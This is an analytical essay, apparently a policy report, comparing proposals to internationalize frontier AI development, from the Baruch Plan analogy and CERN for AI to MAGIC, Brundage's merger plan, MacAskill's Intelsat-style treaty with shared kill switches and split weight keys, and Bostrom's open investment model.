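Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than an agency with limited enforcement powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with a fraction of the powers planned for the Authority, was such an agency, but it did not disarm any country. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, recommends building trust through shared technical standards and outside audits, on the model of the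 American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, before attempting anything as ambitious as the Baruch Plan.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants to pursue the ambitious version from the start. Guerreschi, an Italian activist who convened it in July 2024, says it has ten member organizations, including PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, and more than forty advisers. It had raised $60,000 by early 2026. It asks the United States and China to lead a global treaty that would, at a minimum, reliably prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and grave misuse, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. Guerreschi also lists prominent people who have mentioned the 1946 plan favourably, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, but says they are not members.

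The coalition is trying to persuade about a dozen people who might persuade Donald Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The campaign points out that Baruch gave his speech on the day Trump was born. There is some precedent for the coalition's approach, because a few well-placed officials made international control American policy within months. Truman came to support the idea but had lost interest by the summer.

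## One joint laboratory as the only place for frontier work

People who want governments to pool their work on frontier AI usually call for "a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and seldom cite Baruch's Authority as the model. Some mean a European research centre that would help Europe catch up with the United States and China. Others mean a gradual merger of work that the leading companies now do separately, and a few mean a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly. A plan counts as internationalization only if it takes frontier work out of national control, which CERN has never done with any country's physics.

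### What CERN's members gave up

Twelve European states founded CERN in the early 1950s. Sharma's *Governance of CERN* gives their aims as pooling resources for world-class research facilities, stopping scientists from leaving Europe and restoring peaceful collaboration after the war. They wanted to add facilities that few of them could have afforded alone.

CERN now has 25 member states, which pay according to national income. CERN lists their contributions for 2026 as 1.23 billion Swiss francs, with Germany paying 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1 per cent and France 13.0 per cent. Each member has one vote in the Council, the governing body, so these three countries pay nearly half of this total but have three of the 25 votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the Council aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. A Director-General runs the laboratory,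 and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the organization from military work and requires it to publish its results, but places no similar limits on the members' own laboratories. Article II requires CERN to cooperate with those laboratories as fully as possible and to avoid duplicating their research, so the founders expected national work to continue. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, and they can leave with about a year's notice. France was a member when it exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960, and the test broke no CERN rule.

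A copy of CERN for AI would leave every national programme in place. It would be a form of disarmament only if the founders added a rule that nobody else may do the same work.

### MAGIC, a laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) add that rule in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive work. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, so it is much closer to the Authority of 1946 than to CERN.

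Signatory states would maintain the monopoly by banning all training runs outside the consortium that use more than a set amount of computation, for which the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. Governments would enforce the ban through cloud-computing providers, which most AI companies use and which already track the size of the jobs they host. Later, members would keep a register of advanced chips and stop exporting chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

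A thousand H100s running at a third of their top speed reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. Taken literally, a limit at that level would cover many firms and universities that are nowhere near the frontier in 2026. Hausenloy et al. want to lower the limit over time to keep up with algorithmic progress. Each cut would bring more organizations under the ban, and so would falling chip prices.

The ban applies to new training runs, and the paper has no provision for models that companies have already trained, so a leading state could apparently keep using them. In the terms of Article VI, MAGIC would end the national arms race and put the next generation of systems under joint control, but it wouldn't dismantle the existing arsenal. The leader's advantage would fade if the consortium overtook it.

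Researchers in the consortium would begin with the strongest existing models, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4, and try to build systems that are equally capable but provably safe. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing finished models is too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities during training, and someone must be able to abort the run.

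They accept that safer designs would be less capable and would lose in an open market. This is the paper's best reason for a monopoly, since a ban on competitors would let a slower, safer design survive. They also warn that if the consortium's research produced a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, and the technique leaked, it could be used to make the largest models much stronger. The consortium would therefore have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with members.

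For security, the laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and staff would work in separate compartments, under background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and anyone who left could not do similar work elsewhere. The site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrets can be kept, although Soviet spies were working inside it.

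Members would share the benefits. The consortium would start with narrow scientific systems, and results such as new medicines could be passed on to more countries at little extra cost. If it later built general-purpose systems it judged safe, members would deploy them and divide the profits. The authors admit that open membership and tight security conflict, and they suggest that many states join the ban while few take part in the most sensitive research. For most members, this would resemble the bargain the NPT offers states without nuclear weapons.

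Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether states would accept a ban or what laws it would need. They imagine the United States and a few other countries passing national bans first and turning them into a treaty later. The paper gives no voting rule or budget, so a government could not tell how much say it would have or what it would pay. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous systems and relies on a worldwide cap on computation to keep the consortium out of a race.

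### Brundage's gradual merger

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, published a more incremental four-step plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Under the plan, a civilian project would pool the resources of many countries and companies and in time become the leading developer.

1. Companies and governments jointly design secure chips and data centres. Their target is the highest of the five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, an American research institute, at which even a very capable state should fail to steal them.
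2. They combine their safety research, test one another's models and agree on a plan for building stronger ones. They also settle in public how much risk is acceptable, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.
3. They pool computing power, engineers and secret methods, and use them to take AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the results, mostly as weaker versions distilled from the strongest system.

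Brundage puts security first because pooling the best methods in a place that cannot protect them would hand them to thieves.

Companies would join gradually. One might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 per cent, and so on. Contracts could be written to take effect only once enough others had signed, so that no participant took a large risk alone. This addresses the problem Wallace saw in the Baruch Plan, where one side had to make concessions first. Joining gradually works best for computing power, which a company can add in small amounts and later withdraw, unlike a training method it has shared with its rivals.

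The plan is vaguer about what companies would keep. Brundage doesn't want the project to replace private firms, and less capable AI would stay outside it. But he acknowledges leaving open who may sell what the project invents, and the answer would largely determine what is left for a company whose value depends on selling the best model. The incentives he lists are real but modest, such as prestige, government contracts and a lower risk of being nationalized.

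The United States would lead from the start, with its closest intelligence allies and the most important chipmaking countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Brundage says the question of including China cannot wait too long. Whether a rival frontier project outside the joint laboratory would be illegal depends on how far the merger has progressed.

MAGIC and Brundage's plan would both end a leading state's sole control, but only MAGIC would hold AI near its existing level until someone proved the next step safe. Under Brundage's plan, the companies keep improving their models during the first two steps, and Brundage expects progress to accelerate in the third because chips and methods are more useful together than apart. A government that feared the technology itself would see Brundage's plan as giving up control in return for little restraint on AI.

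### Plans for states that do not lead

Other plans use the same name for a project that would join the race. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that Europe build general-purpose AI that people can trust. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A board of member states would have final control, and two independent boards of experts would check the mission and the decisions to build and release stronger systems.

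The research itself would be modelled less on CERN than on ARPA, the American defence agency that gives programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue a goal. The project is a response to Europe's weak position. European firms lag 40 to 70 per cent behind American ones in adopting AI, and the fear behind the proposal is that Europe will have little influence over an industry based elsewhere.

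*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses a wider group of countries, the "bridge powers", which it defines as those with considerable talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The memo, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative with Yoshua Bengio among its many authors, estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

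According to the memo, such countries can either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners might cut them off or copy their data, or avoid those systems and fall behind. Pooling is supposed to offer a way out. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share one bill. The memo also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and expresses the hope of attracting some of them home.

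None of this requires a leading state to hand over anything. The members don't have frontier AI, and they aim to get it. If the partnership worked, the world would have one more frontier developer and probably more competition, and according to the memo, members' armed forces would benefit too. Under the NPT, the nearest equivalent would be non-nuclear states pooling their money for a joint bomb, which the treaty forbids. The comparison is harsh, since responsible development is a central goal of the memo and the partnership is also meant to give its members a stronger voice in writing international rules. That voice might eventually help bring the leading states into negotiations. But the partnership would depend on chips that American companies sell, so Washington would set limits on its independence.

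A small version of such a project now exists. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Its stated purpose is to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. The partners will combine public computing capacity with private money, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for. It expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. An EU envoy thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and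 China* (2026), so a good part of that time will have passed before the laboratory opens.

| Plan | Members | What a leading state hands over | What its companies hand over | Frontier work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every willing state, perhaps led by the US and China | National control of the next generation of systems | The right to train large models | Illegal |
| Brundage | The US and allies first, China later | Sole control of the strongest systems, by degrees | A growing share of chips, engineers and secret methods | Legal at first, perhaps not later |
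| European "CERN for AI" | EU and EEA states with a few partners | Nothing | Nothing | Continues |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies | Nothing | Nothing | Continues |

Some proposals stop well short of a merger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that competing companies do safety research together while still competing in everything else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for a US-led public-private partnership of allies, which would share the American lead with them and exclude China.

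### Would one developer be safer than several?

The first argument for a monopoly is that it would prevent racing. Several companies now have models of similar quality, and any one that stops to check its work loses ground to the others, while a single developer could stop without falling behind. Brundage adds that a developer with a very large lead discourages reckless newcomers, who could not catch up even if they ignored safety completely. Each project that builds a very powerful system is also another chance for an irreversible mistake, which is a reason to want few projects even without racing.

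The fullest case against a single project is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It considers merging only Western projects, leaving China out. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies but doubts that the gain would be large. Governments could regulate several companies instead, and competition can also improve safety when companies look for faults in one another's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible. This argument is much stronger within one country than between two, because no regulator has power over both American and Chinese companies.

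A joint laboratory could ease or worsen the race with China. Combining all American chips might lengthen the American lead and so make it easier to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying to slow the Americans, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Stopping at the decisive moment would also be politically hard if the project's founders had sold it as the way to beat China. All of these worries weaken if China is a member, so they are minor objections to MAGIC as proposed but serious ones to the early years of Brundage's plan, when the project would be American-led and China would not yet have joined.

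Pausing depends on the same thing. A sole developer could stop for a year without losing its place, which Brundage sees as one of the main benefits, while conceding that the strength of whoever remains outside would limit any pause. Its length would therefore depend on how well members could stop outsiders. States that joined for the medicines and the profits would also have some reason to vote against a long delay.

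Forethought concludes that having one developer would have an unclear net effect on theft. Defenders would have fewer systems to protect, and one large project could afford better protection than any single company, with help from government agencies. But a project with the world's best model would also attract more determined attacks, probably earlier. Forethought adds that a big enough project could be more exposed than several small ones, because it has more people and buildings. It also concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China.

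The damage from a successful theft would also be larger. Someone who stole a monopoly's weights could get a model that nobody else has, whereas a model stolen from a company today will be matched by others within months. The thief would need chips to run the model but could skip the training run that a ban is meant to catch. Brundage proposes finishing the secure data centres before pooling anything valuable, and dividing knowledge inside the project so that one leaker takes only a part, but admits that these divisions might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. A joint project would also have staff from rival states working inside it by right, a difficulty that a national project avoids.

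Nobody seems to deny that an international monopoly might be slow. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. People who want AI to advance more slowly may welcome the delay, but it would slow safety research too. Brundage wants the project to leave companies the work they do better, such as designing chips, and to plan in advance how to shut down if it fails. CERN seeks near-unanimity, which suits a laboratory that plans machines over decades. A joint AI laboratory would need a director with the power to decide alone whether to halt a training run that shows a dangerous ability, because that decision would have to be made the same day.

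### Who would control the only laboratory

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this, but even more sceptical of anyone confident in the opposite view. With no competitor, nobody outside the project would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project could charge what it liked for its services, or keep the best of them for itself. It would also work more closely with its government, and a small group that controlled both might use them to take power permanently. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice without anybody having chosen one, and MAGIC would deliberately create a sole developer. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided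 warning against a single project, accepts that having many separate projects may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Brundage replies that where the most capable systems are located is a separate question from who makes decisions about them. Electricity companies are often local monopolies that governments require to serve everyone, and CERN keeps its machines in one place under the control of many states. Important decisions could require the consent of many members, and citizens chosen by lot could make some of them. Forethought suggests that private companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but it doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could reverse them, while a company with rivals has to behave or lose customers.

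An international project would partly solve this problem, because several governments would have to agree before anyone could drop the rules, and seizing power in one capital would not be enough. But this safeguard works only to the extent that the members actually control the machines. If most of the data centres were in the United States, an American government could send in the police to take them back, regardless of the voting rules. Hausenloy's neutral site is meant to avoid this, but it requires the leading states to ship a huge number of chips to a country that could not defend them.

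Dividing the votes would be just as difficult. CERN can give each state one vote partly because no member contributes more than about a fifth of the money and nothing CERN decides can shift the balance of power. A country that supplied three-quarters of the computing power would hardly accept the same vote as Luxembourg, and smaller members would have little reason to join a project that it could control alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) looks to Intelsat, the satellite consortium of the 1960s, for a compromise.

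## A consortium led by the United States on the model of Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built the first global satellite network. The United States could have built it alone, but in 1964 it brought in its allies, kept a majority of the votes, and accepted that it would probably lose that majority later. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has modeled a joint AI project on Intelsat, with terms that an American government might accept.

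### How Washington shared its satellites

By 1961 the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a second motive: to forestall a private monopoly. AT&T, the telephone company that handled nearly all international calls from the United States, was planning satellites of its own. They would have served mainly the profitable traffic with Europe, while Washington wanted to reach developing countries and win them over. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries, without first consulting any of them.

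The Intelsat talks took two years. American negotiators kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country, and instead dealt with a small group of rich allies. They also settled for interim terms and promised to negotiate permanent ones later.

The interim terms, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. Negotiators based the shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, but also counted long-distance calls within a country, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American figure. Comsat received 61.0 per cent, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1, but the treaty's list adds up to 100 only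 with 61.0.) Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the older members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6.

With more than half the votes, Comsat could carry any ordinary decision alone. Fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and the main contracts, needed 12.5 votes beyond Comsat's own. Britain and France together could supply these, but Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them. If the members stayed deadlocked for sixty days over the first satellites, or over the budgets, contracts and launches for them, the requirement fell to 8.5. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on these questions, but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan agreed with it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

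The members had free use of inventions from the work they paid for, except those related to rockets and launches. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead, so the Americans shared the satellites but not the launchers. Armed forces went on building their own satellites. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), exempts systems that a member sets up "solely for national security purposes".

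The United States lost its majority when that treaty took effect in 1973. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the network, and the other board members shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four board members with two thirds of the votes or all but three members, regardless of voting share. The second option let a nearly united board overrule Washington. Comsat also had to hand management of the network to an international staff by 1979.

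Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, so the American share kept falling as other countries made more calls. By 1996 it was 19 per cent, still the largest of any member, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By then Washington had little interest in protecting the organization. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) describes how a presidential decision in 1984 had allowed American companies to launch rival international systems, and how undersea fibre-optic cables were taking telephone traffic from satellites. Intelsat had 148 member countries when it transferred its satellites to a private company in July 2001, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004).

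Intelsat is a case of a leading state giving up control of a strategic technology on a schedule it had agreed to in advance. Negotiators on both sides expected the American lead to shrink anyway, and Washington gave up later influence, which was already losing value, in exchange for control in the first years, when members would choose the type of satellite. Forethought acknowledges that a government expecting its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to make that trade.

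### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill published "Intelsat for AGI" in January 2026 as a short note with a draft treaty in plain English. He calls it his best guess, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not plan to take the work further. He writes in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

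The nine founding members would be the United States, four countries that already share intelligence with it (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four that matter to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill wants to keep open the chance that China joins. It could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses at the World Trade Organization.

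Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the project approved and they accepted oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. A hundred thousand H100s running at a third of their top speed would need almost a year to reach that limit. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one suggested for MAGIC and would not affect universities or most companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarizes a companion note that defends this narrower kind of ban. According to the note, a project should restrict the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting.

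The project would own its models but pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would attempt without it. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses later. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Founders would pay in proportion to their shares, so the eight smaller ones would together owe about $150 billion of that.

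Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably refrained from training above the limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. Intelsat never had to enforce anything like this. Its permanent treaty obliged members to consult the organization before setting up a rival international system, but the organization could only make recommendations in response.

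### What the votes would decide

Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares in the project, which MacAskill divides into four blocks. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. States in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half of it split equally among countries and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

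Washington would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any proposal and decide most questions alone, since these need only a simple majority. "Major decisions" would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These include the choice of company, the rules for how the models must behave, and the release of a model or its weights.

The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, would be 14.7 points short of the two-thirds needed for a major decision. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so all nine together could pass any major decision without outside votes, but with only a third of a point more than they need. If one founder of average size refused, the others would need votes from outside the group. Suppose the eight smaller founders held equal shares of just under 1.9 per cent each. The United States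 and five of them would meet the requirement that six founders agree, but they would have only 61.4 per cent of the votes and would need another 5.3 points from investors or states in good standing. Any four of the smaller founders could block a major decision with only 7.5 per cent of the shares, because only five founders would be left to support it.

These sums assume that every share carries a vote, but under the proposal companies and individuals may buy shares and may not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement without any ally. It would reach two-thirds once companies and individuals held 22 per cent of the shares.

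The 10 per cent for states in good standing may not carry votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and these states need not be members. The American share of the votes depends on which reading is right and on who buys the shares that are for sale.

| Who can vote | American share of the votes | Can Washington reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
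| Every share votes | 52 of 100, or 52.0% | No |
| States buy the 23 points; states in good standing have no vote | 52 of 90, or 57.8% | No |
| Companies buy the 23 points; states in good standing vote | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy the 23 points; states in good standing have no vote | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Yes |

The United States could start with at least 67.5 per cent of the votes, even before companies buy any shares, because the shares for sale would be offered in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The project would choose its company and write the rules for its models in that early period.

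The requirement in MacAskill's summary that six founders agree would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty omits it. The draft requires only two thirds of the vote share, even to amend the treaty itself, so the United States could pass every major decision alone in the last two cases in the table. The omission is probably a mistake, since MacAskill wants to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. Both Intelsat treaties prevented the largest member from passing decisions alone. The interim one required a fixed number of votes beyond the largest member's, and the permanent one capped the largest member's vote and gave the excess to the others.

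The list of major decisions also leaves out starting or stopping a training run. Members would agree by a two-thirds vote on a safety policy for developing stronger models, but Washington could decide whatever the policy left open. The founders would have to agree before the project deployed a model, but it is unclear whether that covers a model used only for the project's own research. Such a model might be its most important one, because MacAskill expects the critical period to begin when AI can speed up AI research.

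### Locks against the host

The United States would hold half the project's computing power, and the American companies doing the work would employ most of the staff. To guard against the United States seizing the project once it has built AGI, MacAskill proposes to put the other half in other founding countries, give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches for the data centres, and encrypt the model weights so that six founders must agree to unlock them.

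The mathematics for the third safeguard is old and reliable. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Someone first encrypts the weights with a key, which is a single large number *s*. To split the key among nine founders so that any six can recover it, the computer picks five random numbers and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

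doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime number. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so six founders can calculate *s*, which is the value of the curve at zero. Five points fit every possible value of *s* equally well, so five founders who pool their pieces learn nothing. The United States would hold one piece of nine and would need five others.

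This protects weights only in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and training changes them at every step, so an active project would have readable weights on its machines nearly all the time. Six founders might also have to agree every time a data centre restarted, or else leave the key with the machines. Hardware that keeps data encrypted outside the processor would help, but nobody has shown that it can withstand a government with control of the building, the engineers and unlimited time. MacAskill includes the split weights only "if technically feasible".

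If the kill switches work by sending an order to shut down, the host can cut the cable before anyone sends it. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive fresh permission from abroad would work better, because cutting the cable would then stop them. The note does not choose between these designs or make clear whether one founder could press the switch alone. If so, New Zealand would have a veto over the whole project that its votes don't give it, and a hacker who broke into the weakest of nine governments could switch off the world's leading AI programme. If several founders had to act together, the switch would be safer from accidents but slower in an emergency.

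MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. In a footnote he offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder that thought others were cheating could withdraw its contribution but could not destroy the American half.

If an American president sent troops into the data centres and the locks worked, the government would find disabled chips and encrypted files. But it would still have the companies, their engineers, everything they had learned on the project, and the many American chips that the project did not own. It could train a replacement, and the allies would have to hope that this took long enough for them to respond. Their own half of the project would be useful during that time, but only if they had the weights and could run them without American help. If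 someone had secretly kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, the locks would not even cause a delay.

The switches and split keys are therefore best understood as a way to make a takeover slow, visible and damaging to whoever attempts it. This is useful because a president would be much more tempted to take over the project if it could be done in an afternoon without warning than if it meant starting an open fight with eight allies. But no government has tested such a system on frontier AI. When Forethought set out the Intelsat model in 2025, it left open whether members could enforce their commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage, and the 2026 proposal does not settle the question.

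### Whether the leader gives anything up

The United States would lose some of the control it has now. Its companies could not train above the limit without the project's approval, half of the project's machines would be abroad, and Washington would need allied votes to release a model or change the rules for its behaviour. The nuclear equivalent would be Washington promising to let its closest allies veto certain uses of its bombs, while every other country agreed not to build any. Many of those allies would consider that a large concession, but few people would call it disarmament.

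In its overview of the series, Forethought says the core idea is to give other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. MacAskill writes that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". In terms of what the leader gives up, the plan is mostly an American monopoly with partners, and the ban on outside training affects everyone else more than the United States. Like MAGIC, the plan covers only new training, not existing models.

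The United States would still give up control in a limited sense, because it would no longer have sole control. How much this matters depends on the votes and the locks, which are both weaker than they appear in the summary. The United States would give up noticeably more if the founder test were written into the treaty, American votes were capped when companies buy shares, and control over large training runs were on the list of major decisions. These changes would slow ordinary work very little.

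The part of Intelsat that looks most like disarmament is the promise to renegotiate, which MacAskill copies. His treaty is interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But Intelsat's members negotiated while other countries were catching up. The American share fell automatically because votes followed telephone traffic, and the permanent treaty mostly confirmed what everyone expected. In MacAskill's plan, the American share of 52 per cent is not tied to use, and the renegotiation would come after one country had been the largest owner of AGI for up to five years. If AGI is as powerful as he thinks it may be, Washington would have little need to bargain by then, unless its allies had won binding terms at the start.

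Intelsat also asked the United States to share only the civilian side of the technology, so the country kept its rockets and military satellites. An AI project cannot easily make the same division, because its models would suit both civilian and military users. MacAskill's draft has no exception for national security, so the Pentagon would have to give up training its own frontier models and rely on a project in which Germany has a say over deployment. Adding an exception, however, could exempt the most dangerous systems from the ban.

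The plan treats China as a country that should stop. China could not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes Washington would refuse. It could join as an ordinary member and buy shares, but even if it bought all 23 points available, the nine founders could outvote it on everything. Its votes would matter only when the founders disagreed. Keeping China out against its wishes would be a major decision, so in principle Washington could not do that alone, except where companies hold most of the shares for sale.

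If China stayed outside in good standing, it would give up frontier training and receive restricted access, a promise about sovereignty, and a small income. With nearly all countries taking part, the formula would give it a little under 1 per cent of the shares, based on its roughly 17 per cent of the world's population. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members only. China would also have to prove that it had stopped frontier training, but the proposal describes no inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers roughly this bargain to states without nuclear weapons, whereas China already has something close to the AI equivalent of the bomb. Beijing would almost certainly refuse while it believed it could catch up.

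The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat, which caused little concern. Its rival system, Intersputnik, launched in 1971, stayed small and did no harm to Intelsat's customers. A Chinese AI programme outside the consortium would be a much closer rival, and fear of it would push the consortium to hurry. MacAskill lists a race or conflict with an excluded China among the disadvantages of his plan compared with a global project run by the United Nations. He accepts this because he thinks the UN version would give too much to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council.

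Forethought's series also includes a much smaller proposal, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds and convene other countries to draft treaties on what comes next. The United States would give up only that month. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement or the technical details would work. The delegates would also need to work very quickly, since Intelsat's founders took two years to reach an agreement on telephone satellites.

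### Why Washington might agree

MacAskill thinks an international project is possible only if the American government sees it as good for the United States. He lists several attractions, starting with shared costs. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the result would not belong to one country, and some Americans might also prefer to work for an alliance. The most valuable attraction is probably the chip supply. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and a treaty could give the project priority access to them and stop suppliers from selling to countries that refused to join.

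Allies could also apply pressure. They might withhold equipment from the United States or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a programme of their own, as European governments did with Airbus to avoid depending on American airliners. MacAskill mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as extreme possibilities. He admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would seem less so if governments believed that AGI was close and that a country without it might lose its independence.

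Intelsat is evidence that a leader may share when sharing serves its own aims, but it shows little about whether allies can force one to. The United States committed itself to sharing its satellites without serious pressure from its allies, and the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but found that they couldn't. Allies have more to bargain with in AI, as Forethought points out. But the most important supplier is TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. The allies' hold over the supply chain would also weaken as the United States bought enough chips or learned to make more of them at home.

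MacAskill considers two cases. In the first, American officials expect AI to be about as important as electricity, and the plan appeals to them mainly because it splits the cost. In the second, they expect AI to improve itself so fast that a year brings decades of progress. They would then give up far more for security, and the allies' threats would be more believable. He thinks the plan has a better chance in the second case but that the first is more likely. He says less about the risk that a government that believed it was a year away from overwhelming power might be the least willing to share it.

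### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares in the companies

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving frontier AI with private companies and letting people and governments worldwide invest in them. The host country, most likely the United States, would set the safety rules and promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom describes versions with one leading company and with several, and does not choose between them. He sees it as an advantage that the proposal builds on what already exists, so nobody would have to invent an institution in a hurry.

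In one illustration, a single company would issue three kinds of shares with equal claims on profit but one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules, or to key parties at the start. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that powerful investors in many countries would defend the company's property rights to protect their own money, and that a government with a share in the winner would have less reason to race against it.

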